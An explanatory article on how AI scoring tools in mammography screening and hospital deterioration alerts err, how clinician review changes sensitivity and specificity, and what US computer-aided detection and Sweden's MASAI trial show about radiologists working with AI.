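# AI in cancer screening and patient-deterioration alerts, and what clinician review adds

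## How the tools work, how they err and where clinicians come in

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for cancer in screening images and to warn staff that a patient on a ward is getting worse. In nearly all of these uses, a doctor or nurse sees the output and can accept or reject it before it affects the patient. Hospitals rely heavily on this step, called clinician review, because an imperfect tool seems tolerable if a professional checks its work.

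Whether AI helps clinicians and whether clinician review improves on AI alone are separate questions that can have opposite answers. If radiologists in a trial find more cancers with AI than without it, the AI helped them. But that result doesn't show whether their review improved on the AI, because the AI alone might have found even more cancers or sent fewer healthy women for further tests.

### What the tools compute

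Developers build an image tool by training a neural network on a large archive of scans whose outcomes are known. The network adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit those examples. It can then compute a suspicion score for each region of a new mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and one for the whole examination. The radiologist's screen can outline the suspicious regions and show a score beside each. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, reproduce two such cases from an experiment with 14 radiologists. Four of the radiologists recalled a 71-year-old woman with cancer (called her back for further tests) when they read her mammogram unaided, and 11 did so with the AI's outlines. Twelve recalled a 62-year-old woman without cancer when unaided, and seven did so with AI. Both are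 showcase examples of what the software is for.

The tools score examinations on different scales. Transpara, a product used in many European studies, sorts them into ten risk bands, while its competitor ProFound AI gives a number from 0 to 100. A score ranks cases but is not a probability. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, wants trainees to know that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Someone still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a case.

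Deterioration tools use the patient's record to compute an early-warning score, which estimates the risk that the patient will get worse. They draw on vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory results and sometimes nurses' and doctors' notes. Developers train them on past admissions for which they know whether the patient later died, went to intensive care or developed sepsis (life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection). Unlike the image tool, which scores a mammogram once, a deterioration tool recomputes its score as new data arrive, often many times a day. When the score crosses the threshold, the tool alerts a nurse, a doctor or a rapid response team, a group with critical-care skills that comes to deteriorating patients on the wards.

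Unlike images, patient records contain many entries made because a clinician was already worried. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood lactate test, and the order itself then predicts sepsis. A model can therefore score well by flagging patients whom staff already suspect have sepsis.

Most of the deployed products are models that do only one of these jobs. Schiaffino and colleagues reported in August 2025 that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had no clinical applications in breast imaging.

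### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test or alert flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. The clinician who receives a flag, though, wants to know how likely it is to be right, and that is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on both accuracy figures and on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition to begin with:

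positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 700 of 100,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5% flags 560 of them and misses 140. It also flags about 1,490 of the 99,300 women without cancer. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 560 out of roughly 2,050, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flagged women have no cancer, even though the test wrongly flags only 1.5% of women without it. These accuracy figures are close to the 80.5% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives for AI-supported screening in Sweden's MASAI trial.

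Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and even small changes matter. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) tabulates the results of a Danish simulation in which software replaced one of two radiologists, with the same product run at thresholds of 9.57 and 9.71 on a ten-point scale. At the lower threshold, the programme would have recalled 3.36% of women and found 5.53 cancers per 1,000; at the higher one, 2.71% and 5.13. Raising the threshold by 0.14 would therefore have meant 650 fewer recalls and 40 fewer cancers found per 100,000 women. Papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the tool scores a random case above a random non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A tool with a high AUROC can still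 have a low positive predictive value, and a hospital cannot infer from the AUROC how many alerts its nurses will get.

Deterioration on a ward is more common than cancer in screening, but the specificity of the tools is usually worse. For illustration, if 70 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate and an alert has 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, it flags 56 patients correctly and about 140 wrongly. Its positive predictive value is about 29%, much like that in the screening example, even though the condition is ten times as common. Repeated scoring raises the chance of a false alarm. If a stable patient had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each scoring, and the tool scored every 15 minutes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day would be 38% if the scorings were independent. The actual chance would be lower because a patient's readings hardly change between scorings. Specificity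 per score is therefore different from specificity per patient, but published figures mix the two. Many false alerts also lead to alert fatigue, in which staff respond less to alerts after receiving many that needed no action. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely installed American tool, is the standard example of a system likely to cause it.

Sensitivity is hard to measure in screening because women whose mammograms look normal aren't tested further. Missed cases surface later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counts cancers that appear between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. American studies commonly stop at one year. A longer window includes more missed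 cancers, so identical reading yields a lower sensitivity, and comparing percentages across countries is unsafe.

Overdiagnosis also counts as a success on all of these measures. It means detecting a cancer that would never have caused harm, and no one can tell whether it has happened in an individual patient. A tool that finds more cancers may be finding dangerous ones earlier, finding harmless ones that lead to surgery, or both.

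### Where the clinician can stand

Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two clinicians assess each mammogram. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, if both readers mark the mammogram as suspicious, or if they disagree, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting or to arbitration, which settles disagreement between the two readers. AI can enter this pathway at several points, and it can also run triage, using its score to decide how much human attention a case gets. Where the clinician comes in determines which errors they can correct.

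| Clinician's position | What the clinician looks at | What happens to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reads with AI marks on screen | Every scan, with outlines and scores | Marks can rescue an overlooked cancer or prompt a false recall; an unmarked scan can reassure wrongly |
| Reads what triage sends | Only scans above a chosen score | The clinician can dismiss false flags; a cancer below the cut-off stays missed |
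| Acts as one of two readers, with AI as the other | Every scan, usually without the AI's result | Either reader can catch the other's miss; a cancer that both pass stays missed |
| Arbitrates | Only cases on which the readers differ | The arbitrator can settle a split well or badly, and never meets a cancer that both readers passed |
| Responds to an alert | Patients who cross the threshold, besides ordinary rounds | The clinician can dismiss false alerts, and can also dismiss true ones or reach them late |
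| Absent | Nothing | Every AI error stands |

Real workflows combine these approaches. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a design in which the AI counts as the second reader only when its result matches the first human reader's. Otherwise, a second human reads the mammogram. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled any disagreement. A panel of two or three senior readers reviewed a mammogram only if the radiologists had decided against recall but the AI had flagged it. The panel could see the AI's regions of interest. Such a panel can find cancers the earlier readers missed without losing any they found, but it also adds some false recalls.

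Sossavi and colleagues grouped 13 studies, covering about a million screening examinations, by the AI's position in the reading process and pooled the results for each group. They compared each arrangement with conventional reading using risk ratios, where 1.00 means no change. Triage left cancer detection nearly unchanged (1.02), cut recalls by 11% and removed 44% to 70% of initial human reads. Using AI as an independent reader also left detection nearly unchanged (0.98). Recalls averaged 12% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 10% lower to 39% higher, and the effect varied between studies with the threshold and the arbitration rule. For AI marks on screen, the risk ratio for detection was 1.31, but it was based on two studies and its interval ran from 0.90 to 1.91, so the result is close to uninformative.

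Some losses do not appear in the averages. In one simulation from Malmö, Sweden, the software dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring half of 14,772 examinations without a human reading them. Recalls fell from 3.60% to 2.81%, and detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000, or about six fewer cancers in all. Most of the 13 studies are simulations of this kind, which replay decisions that radiologists made without AI and so cannot show whether using it would have changed how they read.

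The role of clinicians who respond to alerts is harder to define, because they do other things between alerts. A nurse may notice that a patient is deteriorating before an alert fires, and may also discount an alert because the patient looks well. Evaluators therefore measure what staff did as well as what the model predicted. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describe a sepsis alert evaluation that tracked deaths, the ratio of alerts to actions, and how often staff started the sepsis protocol.

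### When the clinician must agree, and when either party can act

Two simple rules account for most of what review does to errors.

Suppose that nothing happens unless the clinician agrees with the tool, and that nobody looks at the cases the tool leaves unflagged. Review then cannot add a single true case to those the tool found. It can only pass them on or lose them, so sensitivity can only fall:

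combined sensitivity = AI sensitivity × share of true flags the reviewer accepts

If the AI has a sensitivity of 80% and the reviewer accepts 90% of true flags, their combined sensitivity is 72%. In the screening example, the programme then finds 504 cancers instead of 560. Specificity can only rise, because the reviewer can reject false flags but not add them. If the reviewer rejects 60% of the 1,490 false flags, about 600 remain, specificity rises from 98.5% to 99.4%, and the positive predictive value rises from 27% to 46%. Review therefore spares about 16 healthy women a recall for each additional cancer missed.

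Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on values and partly on whether the clinician sorts the flags better than the score does. A hospital could also reduce false recalls by raising the threshold and employing no reviewer. A reviewer who in effect accepts the high scores and rejects the low ones achieves the same thing at greater expense. To be worth the cost, the clinician needs to use information the score lacks, such as an old surgical scar, a family history or how the patient in the bed looks.

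The 90% is not constant either, because alert fatigue lowers it for true and false alerts alike. If nurses act on half of the true alerts from a tool with 80% sensitivity, the system's sensitivity in practice is 40%.

Now let either party trigger action. A case goes missing only if both miss it, so sensitivity can only rise above that of the AI alone, and specificity can only fall:

combined sensitivity = AI sensitivity + (1 − AI sensitivity) × share of the AI's misses that the clinician catches

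The last term matters most. If a radiologist who finds 75% of cancers unaided had misses that were independent of the AI's, she would catch 105 of the 140 cancers that the AI missed, and the pair would find 95% of all cancers. But faint tumours in dense tissue are hard for both software and people to detect. If she catches only one in five of the AI's misses, the pair finds 84%, hardly better than the AI's 80%. With a specificity of 97%, she also produces about 3,000 false recalls of her own, and the pair produces between 3,000 and 4,500, depending on how many of hers overlap with the AI's.

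In a German simulation in Sossavi and colleagues' review, recalling every woman flagged by either the AI or one radiologist left detection at 6.43 per 1,000 but nearly doubled recalls, from 13.36% to 25.45%. The cohort was unusual, with many dense breasts and mandatory recalls, and the simulation left out the consensus meeting, so the recall figure is an upper bound. The increase still explains why most of the independent-reader designs in the review include an arbitrator. Either reader can flag a case, but the arbitrator has to agree before the programme recalls the woman.

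Both formulas assume that the clinician judges each case as she would without the AI, which may well be false. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, despite other evidence. Experiments that give radiologists wrong AI answers find this effect. If a radiologist looks less hard at a scan because the AI left it unmarked, she no longer provides an independent chance of catching what the AI missed, even though the rule still allows either of them to act.

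### The comparison that isolates review

To learn what review contributes, an experimenter needs the same cases assessed by the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the clinician with AI. Comparing the clinician with AI to the AI alone measures what the clinician adds, and comparing the clinician with AI to the clinician alone measures what the AI adds.

The 72% example shows why an AI-alone arm matters. If radiologists alone would have found 70% of the cancers, a two-arm trial comparing radiologists with and without AI would report a rise from 70% to 72%, and its investigators could fairly conclude that AI helped. An AI-alone arm would have found 80%, but with some 900 more false recalls per 100,000 women. That result would not prove that radiologists should be removed from screening, but it would show the trade-off between finding more cancers and avoiding false recalls, which the two-arm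 trial does not.

Laboratory-style reading experiments fairly often test clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of those also reported results for AI alone. AI-only results are rarer in studies closer to routine care. Only four of the 13 screening studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review included them, and the reviewers left them out of their pooled estimates because they considered AI-only reading to have no direct clinical analogue. That is reasonable for a review of workflows, but it removes the one comparison that could test what the radiologist contributes. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review that pooled 23 studies across cancer types, has the same limitation because its pooled figures don't show how the AI would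 have performed alone. Clinicians had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 82% without AI, and 79% and 87% with it, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

The gap has practical causes. Few ethics committees would let software alone decide who gets a biopsy. Investigators can instead save the AI's scores and work out afterwards what it would have done. But if the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists cleared, she had no follow-up tests, so nobody knows whether she had cancer unless one appears later. The problem is worse for alerts. If a nurse responds to a true alert and treatment prevents the crisis, the record shows a patient who never deteriorated, and the alert looks false.

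Across fields, when researchers have tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together, the combination has tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, few of them with generative AI, and found an average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs did worse than the better of the two when that was the AI, but improved on it when it was the human. A follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), has 1,955 effect sizes, but only 171 come with an AI-alone condition. Pairs beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35.

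These averages need some caution when applied to hospitals. The newer analysis excludes simple predictive models, which many deterioration tools are. Results varied enormously between experiments, across both fields and tasks. Choosing the better of two noisy averages, human alone or AI alone, after the fact also biases the comparison somewhat against the pair. Pairs did better when the human and AI took different sub-tasks than when both worked on the same one, which is relevant to triage, though Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory. Still, the main pattern gives good reason to doubt that a clinician working with an AI must do at least as well as either alone.

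### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

American radiology has already tried clinician review of mammography software on a national scale. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed further tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used CAD on under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and, by 2008, on 74% of those in the Medicare population, at a cost of over $400 million a year.

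The early case for CAD came from tests on selected mammograms, and even there CAD increased recalls of healthy cases as well as cancer detection. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD marks, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without them. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases, up from 16.9%, and all 19 recalled more.

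CAD looked worse in routine practice. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* recounts that in April 2007 Joshua Fenton's team at the University of California, Davis, reported no improvement in diagnostic accuracy at sites that used CAD. The team studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which installed the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the CAD period included only 156 cancers, so the rise could easily be chance. The article was written to report a rival study, by a group under a radiologist named Gromet, in which CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. A later and larger analysis, summarised by NEJM Clinician, did not support the rival study's findings. It covered 1.6 million mammograms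 from 1998 to 2006 and found that specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% where facilities adopted CAD, while sensitivity did not change.

Those studies included early users and old film images. Lehman and colleagues analyzed 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists, and found no gain from CAD on any measure. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without; specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%; both groups had 4.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. The only detection rate that rose with CAD was for ductal carcinoma in situ, from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000. This early growth is confined to the milk ducts and often stays harmless.

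Radiologists had reviewed every prompt, as the design required, and the number of false prompts suggests why this helped so little. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, at best, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on that one mark and dismiss the thousands of others. After correctly dismissing so many, a radiologist has good reason to dismiss the next one, even if it marks a cancer.

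More troublingly, 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. A real fall would mean that they read differently with CAD, since adding prompts to an unchanged reading could not lower sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal when CAD had left it unmarked. They also rightly urge caution. This was a subgroup of an observational study, the typical radiologist in it used CAD for 93% of examinations, and the few readings without CAD may have come from different clinics and different women.

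None of the studies in routine practice tested the software alone, but for CAD this hardly mattered. In the test with 19 radiologists, CAD marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases, so a programme that acted on every mark would have recalled most of the women it screened. CAD therefore needed radiologists to review its marks, even though it didn't measurably help most of them. Current tools perform better on their own. Schiaffino and colleagues cite one that, reading alone and without earlier mammograms for comparison, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on test sets. Deciding whether to overrule such a tool is much harder than deciding whether to dismiss a CAD mark was.

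## Sweden's MASAI trial, in which AI decides whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram

CAD software only marked mammograms, but current tools also produce a score that can determine how many radiologists read each one. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, tested the marks and the score together. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, the AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

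The results came out in three parts. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported a safety check on the first 80,033 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) described the cancers that radiologists found in the whole trial. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers, the trial's primary outcome.

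### From score to recall

After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the examination to one of the two groups. In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0 then scored each examination from 1 to 10. Each whole-number band was meant to hold about a tenth of examinations, but the top band held 7.2%.

One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The top 1% or so, with scores above 9.8, also had an "extra-high risk" flag. The radiologists were told to recall every woman whose examination had this flag unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

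The radiologist could see the AI's score from the start, both in the worklist and beside the image. Examinations that scored 8 or more also had AI marks, which she switched on after first reading the mammogram without them. Lång and colleagues left marks off the other examinations so that they would not distract readers or prompt false recalls. When a mammogram had a second reader, that reader could see the first one's assessment, as in the region's ordinary double reading. Readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

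At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and only radiologists could clear or recall a woman. When the software produced no score, as happened for 368 women, two radiologists read the mammogram, as in ordinary double reading.

Some designs hide the AI's result from the first readers to limit automation bias, and in Germany's PRAIM study the AI alerts a radiologist only after she has read an examination as negative. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the AI's risk score. Radiologists tend to overlook cancers when cancers are rare, so the score was meant to make them more hesitant to dismiss high-risk examinations, and also more hesitant to recall women with low scores. But if the software gives a cancer a score of 3, the only radiologist who reads the examination already knows it was rated low risk, which could make her more likely to miss the cancer.

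### Who took part, and what the radiologists found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. The ethics authority had waived written consent, and 172 women opted out. The trial randomised the remaining 105,934 and excluded 19 of them from the analysis. Neither the women nor the radiographers knew who was in which group. The radiologists did know, but the same 16 read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

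| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% fall in readings comes almost entirely from the cut-off score for a second reading. One reading for each of 53,043 women, a second for the 3,800 who scored 10 and the 368 without a score, and two for each of 2,023 consensus meetings add up to 61,257, nine more than the reported total. Nobody timed the readers, so the trial doesn't show whether the AI made them faster. Lång and colleagues estimated that at 50 examinations an hour, the 36,886 readings saved by the time of the safety check would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months. That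 may be an overestimate, because the readings saved were of lower-scoring mammograms, which are probably the quickest to read.

The investigators had feared that dropping the second reader would mean missing cancers. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual 5. Radiologists instead found more cancers with AI. At the safety check, they had found 244 with it and 203 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. By the end they had found 338 and 262, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gap widened because readers got used to the software and came to trust it, but chance could explain the widening equally well.

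The extra cancer detections came with very few additional false alarms. The AI group had 83 more recalls than the control group, and additional cancers accounted for 76 of them. The positive predictive value of a recall rose from 25.5% to 30.5%. This result is much better than any CAD achieved in routine American practice, and it took far less work.

### What the radiologists did with the scores

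MASAI compared two ways of using radiologists, so it shows whether AI helped them. It had no group in which the AI worked alone. But Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results at the safety check by AI score, and those figures partly show what the radiologists contributed.

| AI score | Radiologists reading | Examinations | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |
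| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |
| No score | Two | 306 | 5 | 0 |

Radiologists rejected most of the false flags at the top of the scale. Among the examinations that scored 10, 490 had the extra-high-risk flag. The radiologists were told to recall nearly all of these women but recalled only 189, of whom 136 (72%) had cancer. If they had recalled all 490, at least 136 (28%) would have had cancer. The radiologists therefore spared some women a needless recall, but they may also have missed some cancers among the 301 women they cleared, who had no further tests at the time.

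In the whole AI group, 28% of recalls found cancer (244 of 861), compared with 25% in the control group. Recalling everyone with the flag would have found about as many cancers per recall as the radiologists did with AI, but it would have missed 108 of the 244 cancers they found. A fair comparison would count the cancers found with the AI's threshold set to produce 861 recalls, but the score bands are too coarse for that.

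Three-quarters of all the examinations had scores at the bottom of the scale. Radiologists found six cancers among them, about one for every 5,000 mammograms. They also recalled 253 women who turned out not to have cancer, 41% of the false recalls in the AI group. Some of these women had reported a lump or another symptom, and the programme recalls such women when the mammogram cannot safely be classed as normal. A programme might reasonably decide that finding six cancers justifies reading the low-scoring mammograms, even though the yield was very low for the effort. The radiologists might also have found more cancers if the low scores had not led them to expect none.

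Lång and colleagues argue that seeing the scores and marks caused no harmful automation bias, because the share of women falsely recalled did not rise. That suggests readers didn't follow wrong flags too readily, but it doesn't show whether they missed cancers because a low score reassured them. The interval cancers are better evidence of such misses, although they cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of losing the second reader.

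### Non-inferiority and the reported 12% reduction

The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The investigators set out to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% because the AI group needed far fewer readings, so they were prepared to accept up to about 19 more interval cancers in a group of this size. The whole confidence interval lay below 1.20, which showed non-inferiority. To show that AI-supported screening was better, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1.00, but it extended to 1.18. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported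 Mammography Screening* gives the same range in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

The two counts, 82 and 93, differ by 11, which is less than the difference of about 13 that chance alone typically produces between counts of this size. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have a good chance of confirming a true 12% reduction at these rates. Gommers and colleagues had about 53,000, and they acknowledged that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

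Much of the coverage nevertheless announced a reduction. The Lancet's press material, which appears in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), states that AI-supported mammography reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after a screen by 12%. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* put the claim in its headline. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, called the decreases significant, but the overall fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* was more careful in one respect, reporting 12% fewer interval cancers and printing the two counts beside the percentage. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial could not establish whether the AI caused the difference.

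Even the non-inferiority result was close. The standard confidence interval formula reproduces the published limits from the counts. If the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the same formula would put the upper limit at 1.21, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. This doesn't suggest that AI-supported screening is worse, since the best single estimate still favours it. But "no more than 20% worse, and possibly better" describes the evidence more accurately than "12% better".

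Separate evidence also suggests that a reduction of roughly this size is plausible. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who had gone on to have interval cancers. According to the summary in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the system correctly located 83 cancers and gave them its top score, and radiologists could see these cancers, at least faintly, in retrospect. Catching all 83 would have cut interval cancers by 19%. The reduction would have been 11% at a threshold that recalled 4% of women, and 5% at one that recalled 1%.

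### Where the sensitivity figures come from

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, unlike the fall in interval cancers. Both figures come from the same counts. The investigators treated the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers as all the cancers that were there to find:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

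Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 cancers detected at screening and 82 diagnosed between screenings) and 73.8% without it (262 and 93). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, with 772 false recalls among 52,623 women without cancer in the AI group and 765 among 52,517 in the control group.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 ÷ 431). A programme can therefore report a clear gain in sensitivity without having prevented any interval cancers. Whether such a gain benefits women depends on what kinds of cancer the extra ones were.

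### Why 76 more detections went with only 11 fewer interval cancers

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens. If all the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer. Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have made the true numbers nearly equal, so the 65 extra diagnoses need an explanation.

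Chance could easily account for 20 or 30 of the 65, but it is unlikely to account for all of them. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in 50.

Many of the rest may be cancers that the radiologists found one screening round early. A slow-growing tumour that readers miss often causes no symptoms before the next screen, which then detects it, so it is never counted as an interval cancer. The types of cancer fit this explanation. Fifty-three of the extra cancers were invasive. The AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of 20 mm or less and 46 more that had not reached the lymph nodes, while the number at stage 2 or above was about the same in both groups (73 and 76).

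Better reading could not have prevented most of the interval cancers either. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 of the women, the radiologists still saw no sign of cancer. If the same share applied in Sweden, only about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers would have been visible at screening, so better reading could not have reduced the number by 76.

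Overdiagnosis is the less welcome explanation. A harmless cancer never appears as an interval cancer if a radiologist misses it, but finding it raises the sensitivity and leads to treatment that the woman didn't need. A trial's detection rate therefore cannot rule out overdiagnosis.

Concerns about overdiagnosis usually focus on in situ cancers, of which screening found 68 in the AI group and 45 in the control group. medwireNews (2023) reports that, after the safety check, outside commentators asked whether the increase reflected overdiagnosis. The interval cancers do not settle the question, because in situ disease seldom causes symptoms, and only seven of the interval cancers in the AI group and four in the control group were in situ. Finding 23 more at screening therefore had no visible benefit within two years. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports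 that sensitivity for in situ cancer was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without.

Hernström and colleagues address the concern about overdiagnosis by reporting the grades of the in situ cancers. Each group had three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the form most likely to stay harmless. Of the 21 additional in situ cases in the AI group, 12 were high grade, which is likely to become invasive, and nine were intermediate grade, which the investigators acknowledge could include some overdiagnosis. The additional invasive cancers also included aggressive types, with 16 triple-negative cancers in the AI group and six in the control group. CAD, by contrast, had increased detection only of in situ disease.

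That answer is good, but it concentrates on in situ cancer. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the slowest-growing grade, with 100 cases against 67. Those 33 extra cases were among 53 additional invasive cancers overall. Grade I tumours are the most likely to have been safe to leave until the next screen, and also the most likely never to have caused harm. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the small, node-negative invasive cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, but small size and clear lymph nodes would be expected in either case.

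Estimates of overdiagnosis in ordinary screening are somewhat reassuring. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* describes a British study that estimated that about 3.7% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed. At that rate, about 13 of the 338 cancers in the AI group and about 10 of the 262 in the control group would be overdiagnosed. But the rate applies to cancers that radiologists already find without AI. Nobody has measured it for cancers found only with AI support, which are fainter and earlier on average.

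The next screening round can distinguish between the two explanations better than any further study of the tumours. If the radiologists found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer left to find next time, and the totals in the two groups should converge. If they found harmless cancers, the gap will remain. Lång and colleagues noted in 2023 that detections usually surge in the first round of a more sensitive test and then level off.

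### How far the result carries

MASAI tested one version of one AI product on mammograms from one manufacturer's machines. Radiologists at a single unit in Malmö did all the reading. Of the 16, 14 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Their recall rate was already very low, at about 2%. The investigators acknowledge most of these limits and warn that less experienced readers might do worse. That matters more here than in most trials because 92% of women had no second reader to correct the first. Trials elsewhere, such as the NHS's EDITH trial, will need to test other software and other readers.

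This approach saves work only where two radiologists would normally read each mammogram. American programmes generally use one, as the radiologists Wendie Berg and Amy Patel pointed out to Hall. The cardiologist Eric Topol raises the same doubt and suggests that American programmes could save work by delegating very low-risk scans to the AI. The AI would then clear some women without any human reading their scans, which MASAI did not test.

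The trial cannot show whether fewer women will die. Interval cancers are a reasonable proxy for deaths, since they tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. In the AI group, 75 interval cancers were invasive and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 89 and 59 in the control group. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that earlier detection had led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers between screens. The difference in aggressive subtypes is the most encouraging, but it could still be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues present all of these comparisons as descriptive only.

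Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. That accurately describes what the trial tested, but the trial had no AI-alone arm, so it cannot show that the radiologist's reading was necessary for the result.

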